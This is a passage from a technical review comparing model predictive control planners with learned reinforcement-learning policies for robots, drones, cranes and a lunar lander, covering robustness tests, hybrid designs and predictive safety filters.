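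A step test with ten attempts per height measured the benefit of the map. The new policy reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the earlier blind policy began to fail at 20 centimetres. In most of the new policy's failures within that range, the robot walked around the step rather than falling. The test compared two learned policies, so it doesn't show whether planning would have done better.

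### Why a learned policy won at drone racing

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, studied which method was more robust and why. Their drone had to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Two of the three controllers used MPC. *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest possible trajectory in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it. *Contouring control* follows a path through the gates but computes its speed along that path during the flight. The third controller was a policy trained with PPO.

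All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in that model with varied thrust and drag, then in a more realistic simulator, and finally on a real drone. Each simulated test had 50 random starting positions.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, varied thrust and drag | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
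| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The percentages are success rates and the times are average lap times. The learned policy was slowest in the simple model but by far the most reliable in every row. Song and colleagues don't state how many real flights the last row covers, though a rate of exactly 85% requires at least 20 attempts.

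Trajectory tracking failed because the fastest flight uses all the available thrust. If the plan calls for an acceleration of 30 m/s² from rest, the drone should cover 15 metres in the first second, ignoring gravity and drag. If the motors deliver 5% less than the model predicts, it covers only 14.25 metres and has no spare thrust to catch up. The reference point keeps moving on schedule and soon enters the next turn, so a controller that steers toward it may cut the corner and hit the gate. Replanning can't help much if every new plan follows the same unrealistic schedule.

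To find out whether the training method or the goal made the difference, Song and colleagues trained a policy to follow the same precomputed flight, with the same cost function as MPC. It followed the flight less accurately than MPC did, and both failed in the realistic simulator. They then trained a policy with their racing reward, this time without domain randomisation:

$$r_k = \|g - p_{k-1}\| - \|g - p_k\| - 0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

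Here $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate, and a crash subtracts 10 points. There is no schedule to follow, so a drone that falls behind continues from where it is. This policy flew nearer the middle of the gates and passed all of them in the realistic simulator.

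The policy performed better because it was trained on a better objective, not because PPO was better at optimising. In the cruise-control simulations, the controller that corrected errors less sharply performed better when the model was wrong. In both cases, the more successful controller gave up some performance under ideal conditions but kept a margin for error.

Song and colleagues count the ability to use the racing reward as an advantage of reinforcement learning, because standard MPC solvers need smooth cost functions and can't handle it. That is true of the solvers they used, but planners that sample candidate plans need only a score for each one, so they could use the reward directly. Such planners would also need a long horizon or a learned terminal cost, because a drone following short plans would probably approach each gate too fast to turn for the next one. Song and colleagues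 didn't test such a planner, so their experiment doesn't rule out using the better goal with one.

The planners could also succeed if they flew more slowly. In earlier work with a lower thrust limit, trajectory tracking completed every flight, at an average of 6.12 seconds per lap. The learned policy's laps took 13% less time, but it failed in 15% of attempts. For a delivery drone, the slower planner might be the better choice.

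Song and colleagues also flew a learned policy on a more powerful drone, and it completed all 15 laps in five flights. In one flight, an old battery caused a large voltage drop that reduced thrust, but the drone only flew slower. This is good evidence that the policy tolerated a weaker motor near the machine's limits. However, 36 motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position, so the flights provide little evidence about robustness to poor measurements.

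### Planners that beat a trained policy

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion*, tested a planner that corrects its own model. Their robot was a real Unitree Go1, which weighs 12 kilograms. The planner treats it as a single rigid body, looks 0.1 seconds ahead and replans 100 times a second. A learned correction estimates how far the model's prediction is off:

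$$f_{\text{res}} = \frac{x_k - x_{k-1}}{\delta t} - f_n(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1})$$

The first term is the state's actual rate of change over a time step $\delta t$, and $f_n$ is the rate the model predicts from the forces $u$ at the feet. On the real robot, the quantities in this formula are hard to measure accurately, so a network estimates $f_{\text{res}}$ from recent joint and motion readings. The planner adds the estimate to its model for the whole 0.1 seconds. A second network, trained with PPO, adjusts where and when the robot puts down its feet.

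In the first test, a 6-kilogram load on the robot's head produced a large model error:

| Controller | With the load | With the load and pushes |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | Failed | Failed |
| MPC with the model correction | Stayed up, but swayed | Failed |
| MPC with both corrections | Stayed up | Stayed up |

MPC alone failed, as the theory predicts, because every new plan left out a load that weighed half as much as the robot. The model correction works like the disturbance estimator in the one-number system. It suits this error because a fixed load exerts a nearly constant force on the body. The correction wasn't enough when the robot was pushed and also had to change its footsteps.

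The second test compared the planner using both corrections to an end-to-end policy trained in the same range of conditions. That range included payloads of up to 5 kilograms, but only on the trunk. Kim and colleagues attached a 3-kilogram payload to both the front and the rear leg on the robot's right side. Both controllers had followed speed commands well without the payload, but with it the policy's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected planner's barely changed.

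This seems to contradict the earlier result with ANYmal, whose policy coped with a payload it had never trained on. One possible reason is that weights on two legs change the robot's motion more than a weight on its body. Memory may also explain the difference. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a steady sideways push moved the robot 35.5% less off course when its policy had two seconds of history than when it had a fiftieth of a second. The policy in the Go1 test may also have been weaker, since it used the network size and training settings of the footstep module, which had a much easier task. In both studies, though, the planner without a correction failed under a heavy load.

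Kim and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran in either hardware test. Their planner also contains trained networks, so the result supports correcting a model during the run more than it supports planning by itself.

The other planner had no learned parts. In *Sampling-Based MuJoCo MPC for Double-Pendulum Sway Suppression on a Shipboard Crane*, Pang, Coiffard and colleagues (2026) mounted a crane with a 2.4-metre boom on a platform that moved like a ship at sea. The crane had to bring a hanging load to a target and stop it swinging. The load swings about both the tip of the boom and its hook, so it behaves like one pendulum hanging from another.

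Pang and colleagues' planner simulates 20 candidate plans at a time, each 0.8 seconds long, and refines them in five rounds. It ran about 50 times a second on a laptop and 40 times a second on a small onboard computer, which was fast enough for a crane that accepts 20 commands a second. They compared it with a learned policy and with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The planner had a significantly lower position error than both in all conditions. When they hung a second load that the model didn't include, the planner's performance declined gradually.

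The waves were partly foreseeable. The planner forecast the platform's motion by assuming that it repeats regularly, which it did in these tests. Such a forecast lets a planner act before a wave arrives, while a policy can do so only if its input contains equivalent information. Pang and colleagues say they still need to test irregular waves.

### Deterministic policy gradients with real objects

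None of the learned controllers discussed so far used DDPG. *FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent descendant of it. In the paper's main task, two robot arms take a pair of wireless earbuds from a tray, insert them into their case, close it and put it down. One policy carries out all eight stages from camera images.

The policy is a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps. It first learns from human demonstrations and then, as in DDPG, from the slope of a critic:

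$$a^* = \hat a + \alpha\,\frac{\|u\|}{\|g\|}\,g, \qquad g = \nabla_a \min(Q_1, Q_2)$$

Here $\hat a$ is an estimate of the policy's action, and $g$ is the direction in which the lower of two critics' estimates rises fastest. The factor in front of $g$ sets the step size, where $u$ is the change from noise to the demonstrated action and α is a constant. Training moves the policy towards the improved action $a^*$, while a second term keeps it close to the demonstrations. After this *offline* training on recorded data, *online* training continues with the robot's own attempts.

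Shi and colleagues then interfered with the task in four ways, 50 times each:

| What a person did | Recovery before online training | Recovery after online training |
|---|---|---|
| Put a grasped case or earbud back in the tray | 78% | 92% |
| Opened a closed case or closed an open one | 82% | 94% |
| Dislodged an inserted earbud | 86% | 92% |
| Rearranged the tray while the robot was reaching | 70% | 88% |

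Over all four disturbances, recoveries rose from 158 to 183 out of 200, which is unlikely to be due to chance if the trials were independent. The improvement for any single disturbance is much less certain, with only 50 trials each. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 34 percentage points for the rearranged tray, and from about −6 to 18 for the dislodged earbud.

Before online training, the policy had the most trouble with the rearranged tray, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations. With an earbud back in the tray, the scene looks much like the beginning of an ordinary stage, so the policy only has to start again. But the demonstrations include nothing like a tray that changes while the arm is reaching for it. This fits the theory that how unusual an event is matters less than whether it leads to an unfamiliar state.

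The experiment shows that a policy trained with deterministic policy gradients can recover from many disturbances on a real machine without planning, and that more experience improves its recovery. The disturbances may have been less unforeseen after online training, because the robot's own mistakes can produce similar situations. The experiment didn't include a planner for comparison, so it can't show which method is more reliable.

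Shi and colleagues also tested the critic's slopes, which Lillicrap and colleagues hadn't done for DDPG. They took actions from a policy trained only to imitate people and checked whether those in the direction the critic favoured led to more progress. The correlation was 0.36 for the earbud task and 0.28 for cooking scrambled eggs, so the slopes contained a little useful information in familiar states. Shi and colleagues say this doesn't show that the slopes are reliable in other states.

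### How much domain randomisation contributes

Domain randomisation is the usual explanation for why policies trained in simulators work on real machines. ANYmal's blind policy trained with varied friction, pushes and sensor noise. The drone's policy trained with varied drag and thrust, and the Go1's with varied payloads, friction, ground and centre of mass. But none of these studies compares the same policy on hardware with and without randomisation, so it is unclear how much randomisation itself contributed.

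The indirect evidence suggests that randomisation helps but isn't sufficient. Lee and colleagues found that randomisation and a realistic model of the motors didn't produce robust walking on rough ground by themselves. They also needed the history, the teacher and a training program that kept choosing terrain of medium difficulty. The racing policy coped with the realistic simulator even without randomisation, so its reward must account for much of its robustness. On the Go1, training with loads on the trunk didn't prepare the policy for a lighter load on the legs.

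In the Yonsei lecture notes, Lee warns that randomising over a wide range in simulation can make a policy cautious and less precise, and therefore recommends measuring the machine first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Song and colleagues did this with a drone, carefully measuring it and its delay, then varying the drag and thrust, which are hard to determine.

Many simulators pause simulated time while a controller computes, so Lee also suggests measuring the delay from sensor to motor and how much it varies, and reproducing both in training.

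### What a few successful runs can establish

A robot that climbs a step in ten out of ten attempts may still have a failure rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. At the same level, four hours without a failure in the DARPA competition are consistent with an average of one failure every 80 minutes. Tests of this size can show a large advantage over a controller that keeps falling, but not that a machine is safe to leave alone for a month.

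Whether a run succeeds also depends on who chooses the route and what counts as a failure. ANYmal's blind policy follows directions from a person or a navigation program, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge it will walk off a cliff if told to, so a careful operator can make it look more robust than it is. Researchers also have an incentive to publish striking demonstrations, and readers can't tell how many less successful ones they left out. Controlled tests like those on steps have less of this problem because they include the failures.

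Unequal engineering effort can favour either side. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) found that earlier studies comparing learned and classical drone controllers had often given the learned controller better access to the task's objective, to representative data for tuning, and to information about the path ahead. Each of these differences could lead to a wrong conclusion. The classical controllers in that study used geometric feedback rules rather than MPC, but the same concerns apply to planners. In the drone race, the difference in objectives was the main finding. On the crane, only the planner had a forecast, and its designers had tuned its cost function on the machine until it balanced speed against swinging.

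It is also hard to know what lay outside a policy's training. ANYmal's simulator had no mud, but it did include slipping feet, sideways forces and feet caught on obstacles. For a blind policy, mud may resemble a mixture of these. The size of a disturbance can also be a misleading guide to how well a policy will cope. In simulations for *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a learned policy recovered fully from pushes far stronger than any in its training, but the Go1's policy struggled with a 3-kilogram payload although it had trained with 5 kilograms.

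Researchers could record the policy's inputs on the real machine and measure how far they lie from the training inputs. Fast-TD-MPC's gate already computes a similar distance to decide when to plan. For a policy with memory, researchers would have to compare whole sequences of inputs, because a new sequence can be made up of familiar inputs.

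## Experiments on controllers that combine the two

The planner that beat a trained policy on the Go1 robot relied on two trained networks, and many other controllers also combine planning with learning. The survey by Reiter and colleagues groups these combinations by the planner's role in an actor-critic algorithm such as DDPG. The planner can be an expert that the actor learns to copy, run on the machine as part of the policy, or serve as the critic. Each combination is meant to address a particular weakness of planning or of trained policies, but it relies on a learned network or a model that may be wrong in new conditions.

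### A critic at the end of the plan

A learned critic can serve as the terminal cost of a short plan, as it does in TD-MPC2:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\,\ell(x_i, a_i) + \gamma^N \hat J(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0 = \text{the measured state}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \hat f(x_i, a_i), \qquad a_i \in U$$

Here $\hat J$ is the critic's estimate of all costs from the end of the plan onwards.

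The critic's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. In the one-number system with a cost of $x^2 + 3u^2$ per step, the true remaining cost is about $5.31x^2$. If the critic estimates it as $px^2$, a planner that looks one step ahead multiplies the state by $4.5/(3+p)$, so the state shrinks whenever $p$ is above 1.5. The critic can therefore underestimate the cost by about 70% without making the system unstable.

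An error in the shape of the critic's estimate does more harm. Suppose the critic trained only on states up to 0.5 and its estimate stays constant beyond that. From 1.6, no action can bring the state below 0.5 in one step, so the critic gives every action the same future cost. A one-step planner then minimizes control effort by doing nothing, and the state jumps to 2.4, beyond recovery. With a three-step horizon, the planner calculates the cost of the next two states itself and applies full force, even though the critic is just as wrong.

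Reiter, Ghezzi and colleagues (2025), in *AC4MPC*, prove a bound that describes this benefit of longer plans. Their controller optimises $N$ steps, predicts $R$ more steps in which the trained policy chooses the actions, and only then uses the critic. If $J$ is its total discounted cost and $J_\pi$ is the cost of running the policy alone, then

$$J \le J_\pi - \sigma + \gamma^{N+R}\left(\varepsilon + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

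The term σ is the first plan's predicted cost reduction relative to the policy's own actions. The critic overestimates the policy's cost by at most ε. Its estimate for a state is at most δ below the next step's cost plus the discounted estimate for the following state. The solver may stop at a local minimum, as long as each plan is no worse than its starting guess.

The bound is loose, as Reiter and colleagues acknowledge. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 82δ when the controller looks 20 steps ahead and 37δ when it looks 100 steps ahead. The proof also assumes an exact model and requires ε and δ to hold in every state, but nobody knows how large these errors are in states absent from training. Reiter and colleagues advise against adding the planner if the policy is already close to optimal, because the planner can improve it only slightly and the critic's errors may make the controller worse.

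### A policy that suggests where to search

AC4MPC also addresses local minima. The controller improves its previous plan and runs a second search starting from the actions that the trained policy would take. It then applies the first action of whichever plan has the lower predicted cost.

In a simulated test, a vehicle with a weak motor has to climb a snowy slope. Like the pendulum, it must first move away from its goal to build up speed. A plain planner that looked 2 seconds ahead often got stuck. Starting its search from the policy's actions or adding the critic to its cost helped only slightly when done alone. With both changes, the controller came closer to the optimal cost than any other method in the test, including the policy alone. The planner seems to need both because it must include backing away among the plans it tries and rank that plan above standing still.

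The second task was to overtake two slower cars on a randomly curved road. Reiter and colleagues ran each controller in the same 100 random scenarios, with three training runs for the learned parts. A plain planner with a 1-second horizon performed about as well as the trained policies, and one with a 3-second horizon did much better. At 6 seconds, the planner did worse than the policies because it sometimes got stuck in local minima around the other cars. The combined controller had a lower cost than either the planner or the policies at short and long horizons. The critic helped most when the horizon was short, and the policy's suggestions helped most when it was long.

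The critic also kept the solver from converging properly until Reiter and colleagues cut the critic's weight to a tenth. They describe this tuning as the hardest part of the task.

These gains were measured on random roads and traffic, but in the same kind of scenario the policies had trained on. The one robustness test, on the snowy slope, changed the vehicle's mass in the planner's model. The cost barely changed up to a mismatch of 200%, then rose sharply. The vehicle itself stayed the same, so the policy and the critic still suited it and could make up for some of the planner's error. If a real vehicle carried a heavier load, the model, the policy and the critic would all be wrong at once.

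### Adding a planner after the physics has changed

In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) ran this harder test in simulation. They trained a policy, a critic and several world models for an arm that reaches for a target and for a one-legged hopping robot. They then changed the arm's damping and gear ratio, and the hopper's torso mass and friction. Without retraining anything, they compared the policy alone with planners that used the same policy, critic and world models.

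Ordinary planning made the arm noticeably more robust, but in many of the other tests it contributed nothing. A pessimistic version of the planner lost less performance than the policy in every test. It replaced each predicted state $\hat s$ with the worst state nearby, according to the critic $V$:

$$\hat s + d, \qquad d = \arg\min_{\|d\| \le r} V(\hat s + d)$$

A plan for the hopper therefore had to work even if the robot ended up a little closer to falling than the world model predicted. The model did not include the new mass or friction, so the planner only left a larger margin for error, much as the racing policy did by flying nearer the middle of the gates.

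The planner also cut its predictions short wherever the world models' outputs differed too much. When Herremans and colleagues removed this cut-off in a test on the arm, the planner did worse than the policy it was meant to improve. This result is the clearest evidence that adding a planner to a trained policy can reduce its robustness. The search found plans that looked good only because the models were wrong, as the theory of learned models predicts.

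The comparison used five trained agents per task and 20 runs for each agent and condition. The method does not correct the critic's errors, because it uses the critic to determine which nearby states are bad, and the critic was trained on the unchanged robot. The designer also has to choose the radius $r$, which requires a rough advance estimate of how large the errors will be. For the hopper with a changed mass, values from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, but 0.12 was too cautious.

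### A planner as teacher

If planning is too slow for the machine, a network can learn to copy the planner. But a finished planner's runs contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, a problem that Goh and colleagues' imitator also had.

Tube MPC can supply the missing examples because it defines an action for every state in the tube, including those the planned path never visits. In the one-number system with pushes of up to 0.1, the planned action at a planned state of 1.6 is −0.85. The feedback rule $u = v - 1.5(x - z)$ gives −1 if the real state is 1.7 and −0.7 if it is 1.5. One planned state can therefore yield any number of training examples without another optimisation. From these examples, the network also learns how strongly to respond to an error.

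Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, used this method on a real drone. The network needed one demonstration, a single run of the planner, to follow a path in wind that was absent from training. It needed two demonstrations and less than 100 seconds of training to perform a full flip, whereas an earlier project on drone acrobatics had collected 150 demonstrations. The network computes an action in about 15 microseconds.

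In simulations, Tagliabue and How compared their method with domain randomisation and with DAgger, which lets the network control the drone and uses the planner to compute what the network should have done in the states it reaches. Their method needed fewer demonstrations and less training time, and it coped better with disturbances that were absent from training. They report robustness to perturbations of up to 30%, compared with 3.3% for an earlier method that took extra examples from near the planner's path without using a tube.

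The designers had anticipated the size of the disturbances, although the policy had not been trained under them. They specify a bound on the disturbances, which sets the width of the tube and therefore which extra states the network is trained on. Outside the tube, the network has to extrapolate without a planner.

*Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) simulated landings on an asteroid and on the comet 67P with two networks, one trained to copy a database of trajectories and the other trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). At the comet, errors in the spacecraft's estimate of its own position and speed carried the copying network well outside its training trajectories, and it never reached the target. The reinforcement learning network did better in most of the tests. Neither network had a planner, so this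 advantage came from the training method.

### DDPG as a correction to a copied planner

Jia and Bajaj (2025), in *On Architectures for Combining Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, continued training a learned copy of a planner on the real machine. The controller has to swing a motor-driven arm from side to side while keeping a pendulum upright on the end of it. The original planner used a linear model with the manufacturer's parameter values and looked half a second ahead.

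The experiments used DDPG in two ways. In one, the actor started as a copy of the planner, and DDPG then adjusted all its weights. In the other, the copy stayed frozen and supplied up to 12 volts, while a DDPG actor added a correction of at most 3 volts. Training used only swings with an amplitude of 1 radian. The table shows the average cost on the real pendulum over five trials, where lower is better.

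| Amplitude of the swing | MPC | Copy of MPC | Copy retrained with DDPG | Copy plus DDPG correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.05 | 28.79 | 26.78 | 16.24 |
| 0.8 | 32.91 | 34.70 | 31.97 | 26.20 |
| 1.0 (training) | 38.39 | 40.27 | 36.53 | 33.34 |
| 1.2 | 46.07 | 47.01 | 44.30 | 40.41 |
| 1.4 | 57.93 | 59.91 | 55.04 | 51.24 |

The separate correction reduced MPC's cost by 13% at the training amplitude and by 12% to 40% at the other amplitudes. DDPG can therefore learn a correction that also works for somewhat different targets, possibly because the same friction and motor errors affect swings of every size.

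The table doesn't show how the controllers respond to a changed machine, and Jia and Bajaj included no pushes or added weights. DDPG trained on the same pendulum it was tested on, while the planner kept its original model, so part of the gain comes from giving only DDPG data from the real system. The combined controller could also use 15 volts and the planner only 12, though this may not matter for such gentle movements.

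At an amplitude of 1, MPC's cost was 3.09 in simulation with an exact model and 38.39 on the real pendulum. If the two figures are comparable, the trained DDPG correction removed only about a seventh of the difference.

The 3-volt limit prevents a bad correction from taking over completely, but it also restricts how much DDPG can help if the copied planner is badly wrong. On the Go1, by contrast, part of the correction enters the planner's model.

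### Predictive safety filters

A trained policy may perform well nearly all the time and still make an occasional dangerous choice. A *predictive safety filter* checks each action before the machine carries it out. It looks for the smallest change to the policy's action $\mu(x)$ that leaves a safe way to continue:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \|a_0 - \mu(x)\|^2$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = \hat f(x_i, a_i), \qquad a_i \in U, \qquad x_i \in X, \qquad x_N \in X_f$$

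The filter imposes the same conditions as MPC with a terminal set, but its cost contains no goal. If a safe plan can begin with the policy's action, the filter leaves that action unchanged. With an exact model, the rest of each plan stays available as a backup, for the same reason that MPC keeps finding feasible plans.

The policy that never applied more than 0.75 in the one-number system failed from a start at 1.6. Add a filter that looks three steps ahead and requires each plan to end within 2/3 of zero. It raises the first action to about 0.993, which brings the state to 1.41. From there, the policy's own actions are safe and the state goes

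$$1.6 \to 1.41 \to 1.36 \to 1.29 \to 1.19 \to 1.03 \to 0.80 \to 0.45 \to 0$$

The filter intervenes only once and makes the policy safe. The policy still takes eight steps, though, while the planner from the earlier example needed four from the same start.

The filter's weakness is its prediction model. If the actuator delivers only 80% of each command, full force can still recover a start at 1.5. But the filter's model assumes full strength, so the filter raises the policy's action from 0.75 only to 0.84, which would be just enough at full strength. The state moves to 1.58, 1.60 and then 1.606, where recovery is no longer possible. The filter approved every action, but all its backup plans relied on force that the actuator didn't have. A designer can allow for this by adding a tube or assuming a weaker actuator, but the filter will then intervene more often.

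Jia and Bajaj used a simpler version of this filter to protect their pendulum while DDPG was learning. When the rod leaned by more than 0.4 radians or the arm turned by more than 1.5 radians, the program stopped the training run and the copied planner took over until the system was stable. The pendulum never exceeded its physical limits during training. However, this kind of switch depends only on the present state, so its limits must be tight enough that the backup controller can always recover. A predictive filter uses its model at each step to check whether recovery is possible.

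### Tuning the planner's model and cost

An engineer usually chooses a planner's cost function by hand and fits its model to recorded motion. Reinforcement learning can instead adjust both according to how well the controller performs. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a theoretical result behind this approach. Under certain conditions, MPC with an inaccurate model can still be optimal if its other parameters are adjusted to compensate.

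The weak actuator in the one-number system shows how. At a strength of 0.3, the planner that assumed full strength chose $u = -1.5x$, which was too weak to stop the state from growing. Suppose that learning adds a term to its cost:

$$(1.5x + u)^2 + xu$$

The minimum is now at $u = -2x$, a rule that a policy trained across a range of strengths could also learn. The model wrongly predicts that this command will overshoot zero, but the planner now stabilises the system. Like that policy, the planner still fails if the strength drops below 0.25, because it has no estimator to track the change.

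Tuning also requires knowing how a change in the cost function affects the real machine, and an inaccurate model can predict this effect incorrectly. *Policy Optimization for Unknown Systems using Differentiable MPC* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2026) therefore combines gradients calculated from the model with gradient estimates that don't depend on it.

Another obstacle is computing time, because the learning algorithm has to solve the planning problem for every example and work out how the solution depends on each parameter. *MPCritic* (Lawrence, Banker and Mesbah, 2025) avoids this by replacing the solver with a network during training. For a system with 128 state variables, calculating the derivatives for 256 examples took 2.5 hours with the solver and 6 milliseconds with the network. The planner's predicted cost serves as the critic. When the controller runs on the machine, it uses the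 real solver instead of the network.

One experiment compared a planner with a policy trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG, on an unstable linear system with four state variables and four actions. The planner looked ten steps ahead and learned its model, step cost and terminal cost. After 500,000 steps, the tuned planner's average return was −64.7, against −135.9 for the policy, and it varied far less between runs. The planner broke the limit on the state at most 3 times in a 50-step run, while the policy did so up to 49 times.

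The difference in violations is partly due to the set-up, because the planner's constraints included the limit and the policy's reward didn't. Lawrence and colleagues point out that a penalty in the reward could encourage the policy to respect the limit but wouldn't guarantee it. The planner also had the considerable advantage of learning a linear model of a linear system. The experiment shows that the tuned planner learned faster and more reliably, but it doesn't test the planner under unforeseen conditions, because both controllers ran in the environment they had trained in.

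### Landing on the Moon

*Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced Model Predictive Control with Application to Autonomous Planetary Landing* (2026) has a design better suited to that question. It compares a combined controller with MPC alone and a learned policy alone, in both the disturbed environment used for training and a more difficult one. The task is to land a spacecraft gently at a chosen point on the Moon.

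In the combined controller, a learning agent sets the parameters of a quadratic cost function, which the planner uses to compute the actions. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2023) introduced a related design for fast drones, with a planner after the last layer of the actor network. In the lunar study, the agent trains with disturbances that are missing from the planner's model. This training is meant to teach the agent how the disturbances affect a whole descent, including effects beyond the planner's horizon, while the planner still enforces the limits on the spacecraft.

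A simplified landing shows why the cost matters so much. Suppose a lander is falling at 30 metres per second. Its engine can slow it by 3 m/s², less the Moon's gravity of 1.62. If the engine delivers a fraction $b$ of its thrust and brakes fully from a height $h$, the speed at the ground is

$$v = \sqrt{30^2 - 2\,(3b - 1.62)\,h}$$

With full thrust, the lander needs 326 metres to stop. A planner that mainly minimises fuel use would start braking close to that height. If the engine then delivers only 95% of its thrust, the lander hits the ground at 10 metres per second. Replanning can't prevent this because the engine is already at its limit.

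Training with varying thrust would penalize such crashes. The agent could learn to raise the penalty on speed until the planner starts braking at 417 metres, early enough for an engine delivering 90% of its thrust. The planner's model would still be wrong, but its plans would leave room for the error. If the engine delivered only 85%, the lander would again crash, at 11 metres per second or more. A learned cost can therefore provide a margin for the disturbances met in training but may not cover larger ones.

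Similarly, a planner can enforce a limit on speed or position in its predictions, but an unmodelled disturbance may still push the real spacecraft past that limit. If the agent chooses new cost parameters at each step, its network may also give poor values in unfamiliar states, and the planner would then optimize a bad objective.

According to the study's abstract, the training made MPC more robust, but the abstract gives no landing errors or success rates for either environment. The three-way comparison can separate some of the possible causes. If the combined controller beats MPC alone, the reason could simply be tuning on the disturbances, which an engineer might also have done by hand. Beating the policy would be better evidence that planning helps, provided that the policy trained on the same disturbances for as long and with an equally suitable reward.

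How the combined lander's lead changes between the two environments matters as well as the final ranking. If it has a similar lead in both, as TD-MPC2's planner had over its own policy on DMControl, planning has made it a better controller in general, and the harder test adds little evidence that it copes better with unforeseen conditions. A larger lead in the harder environment would be evidence of robustness.

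Random disturbances can leave important failures undetected, even in a harder environment. The lander takes about 22 seconds to brake from 30 metres per second. If its thrust error changes randomly every second between −5% and 5%, the average error over that time is usually less than 1%. A constant 5% loss of thrust is within the same limits but causes the crash described above.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) uses a second learning agent to search for such cases. This agent chooses disturbances within physical limits to make the landing as bad as possible, and the two agents train in turn. In preliminary simulations with three degrees of freedom, it found weaknesses that random disturbances had missed. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues see early signs that training against this opponent also improves robustness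 to new disturbances, but say that this will take a longer training campaign. A similar opponent could test a combined controller and might find errors in both the planner's model and the learned networks.
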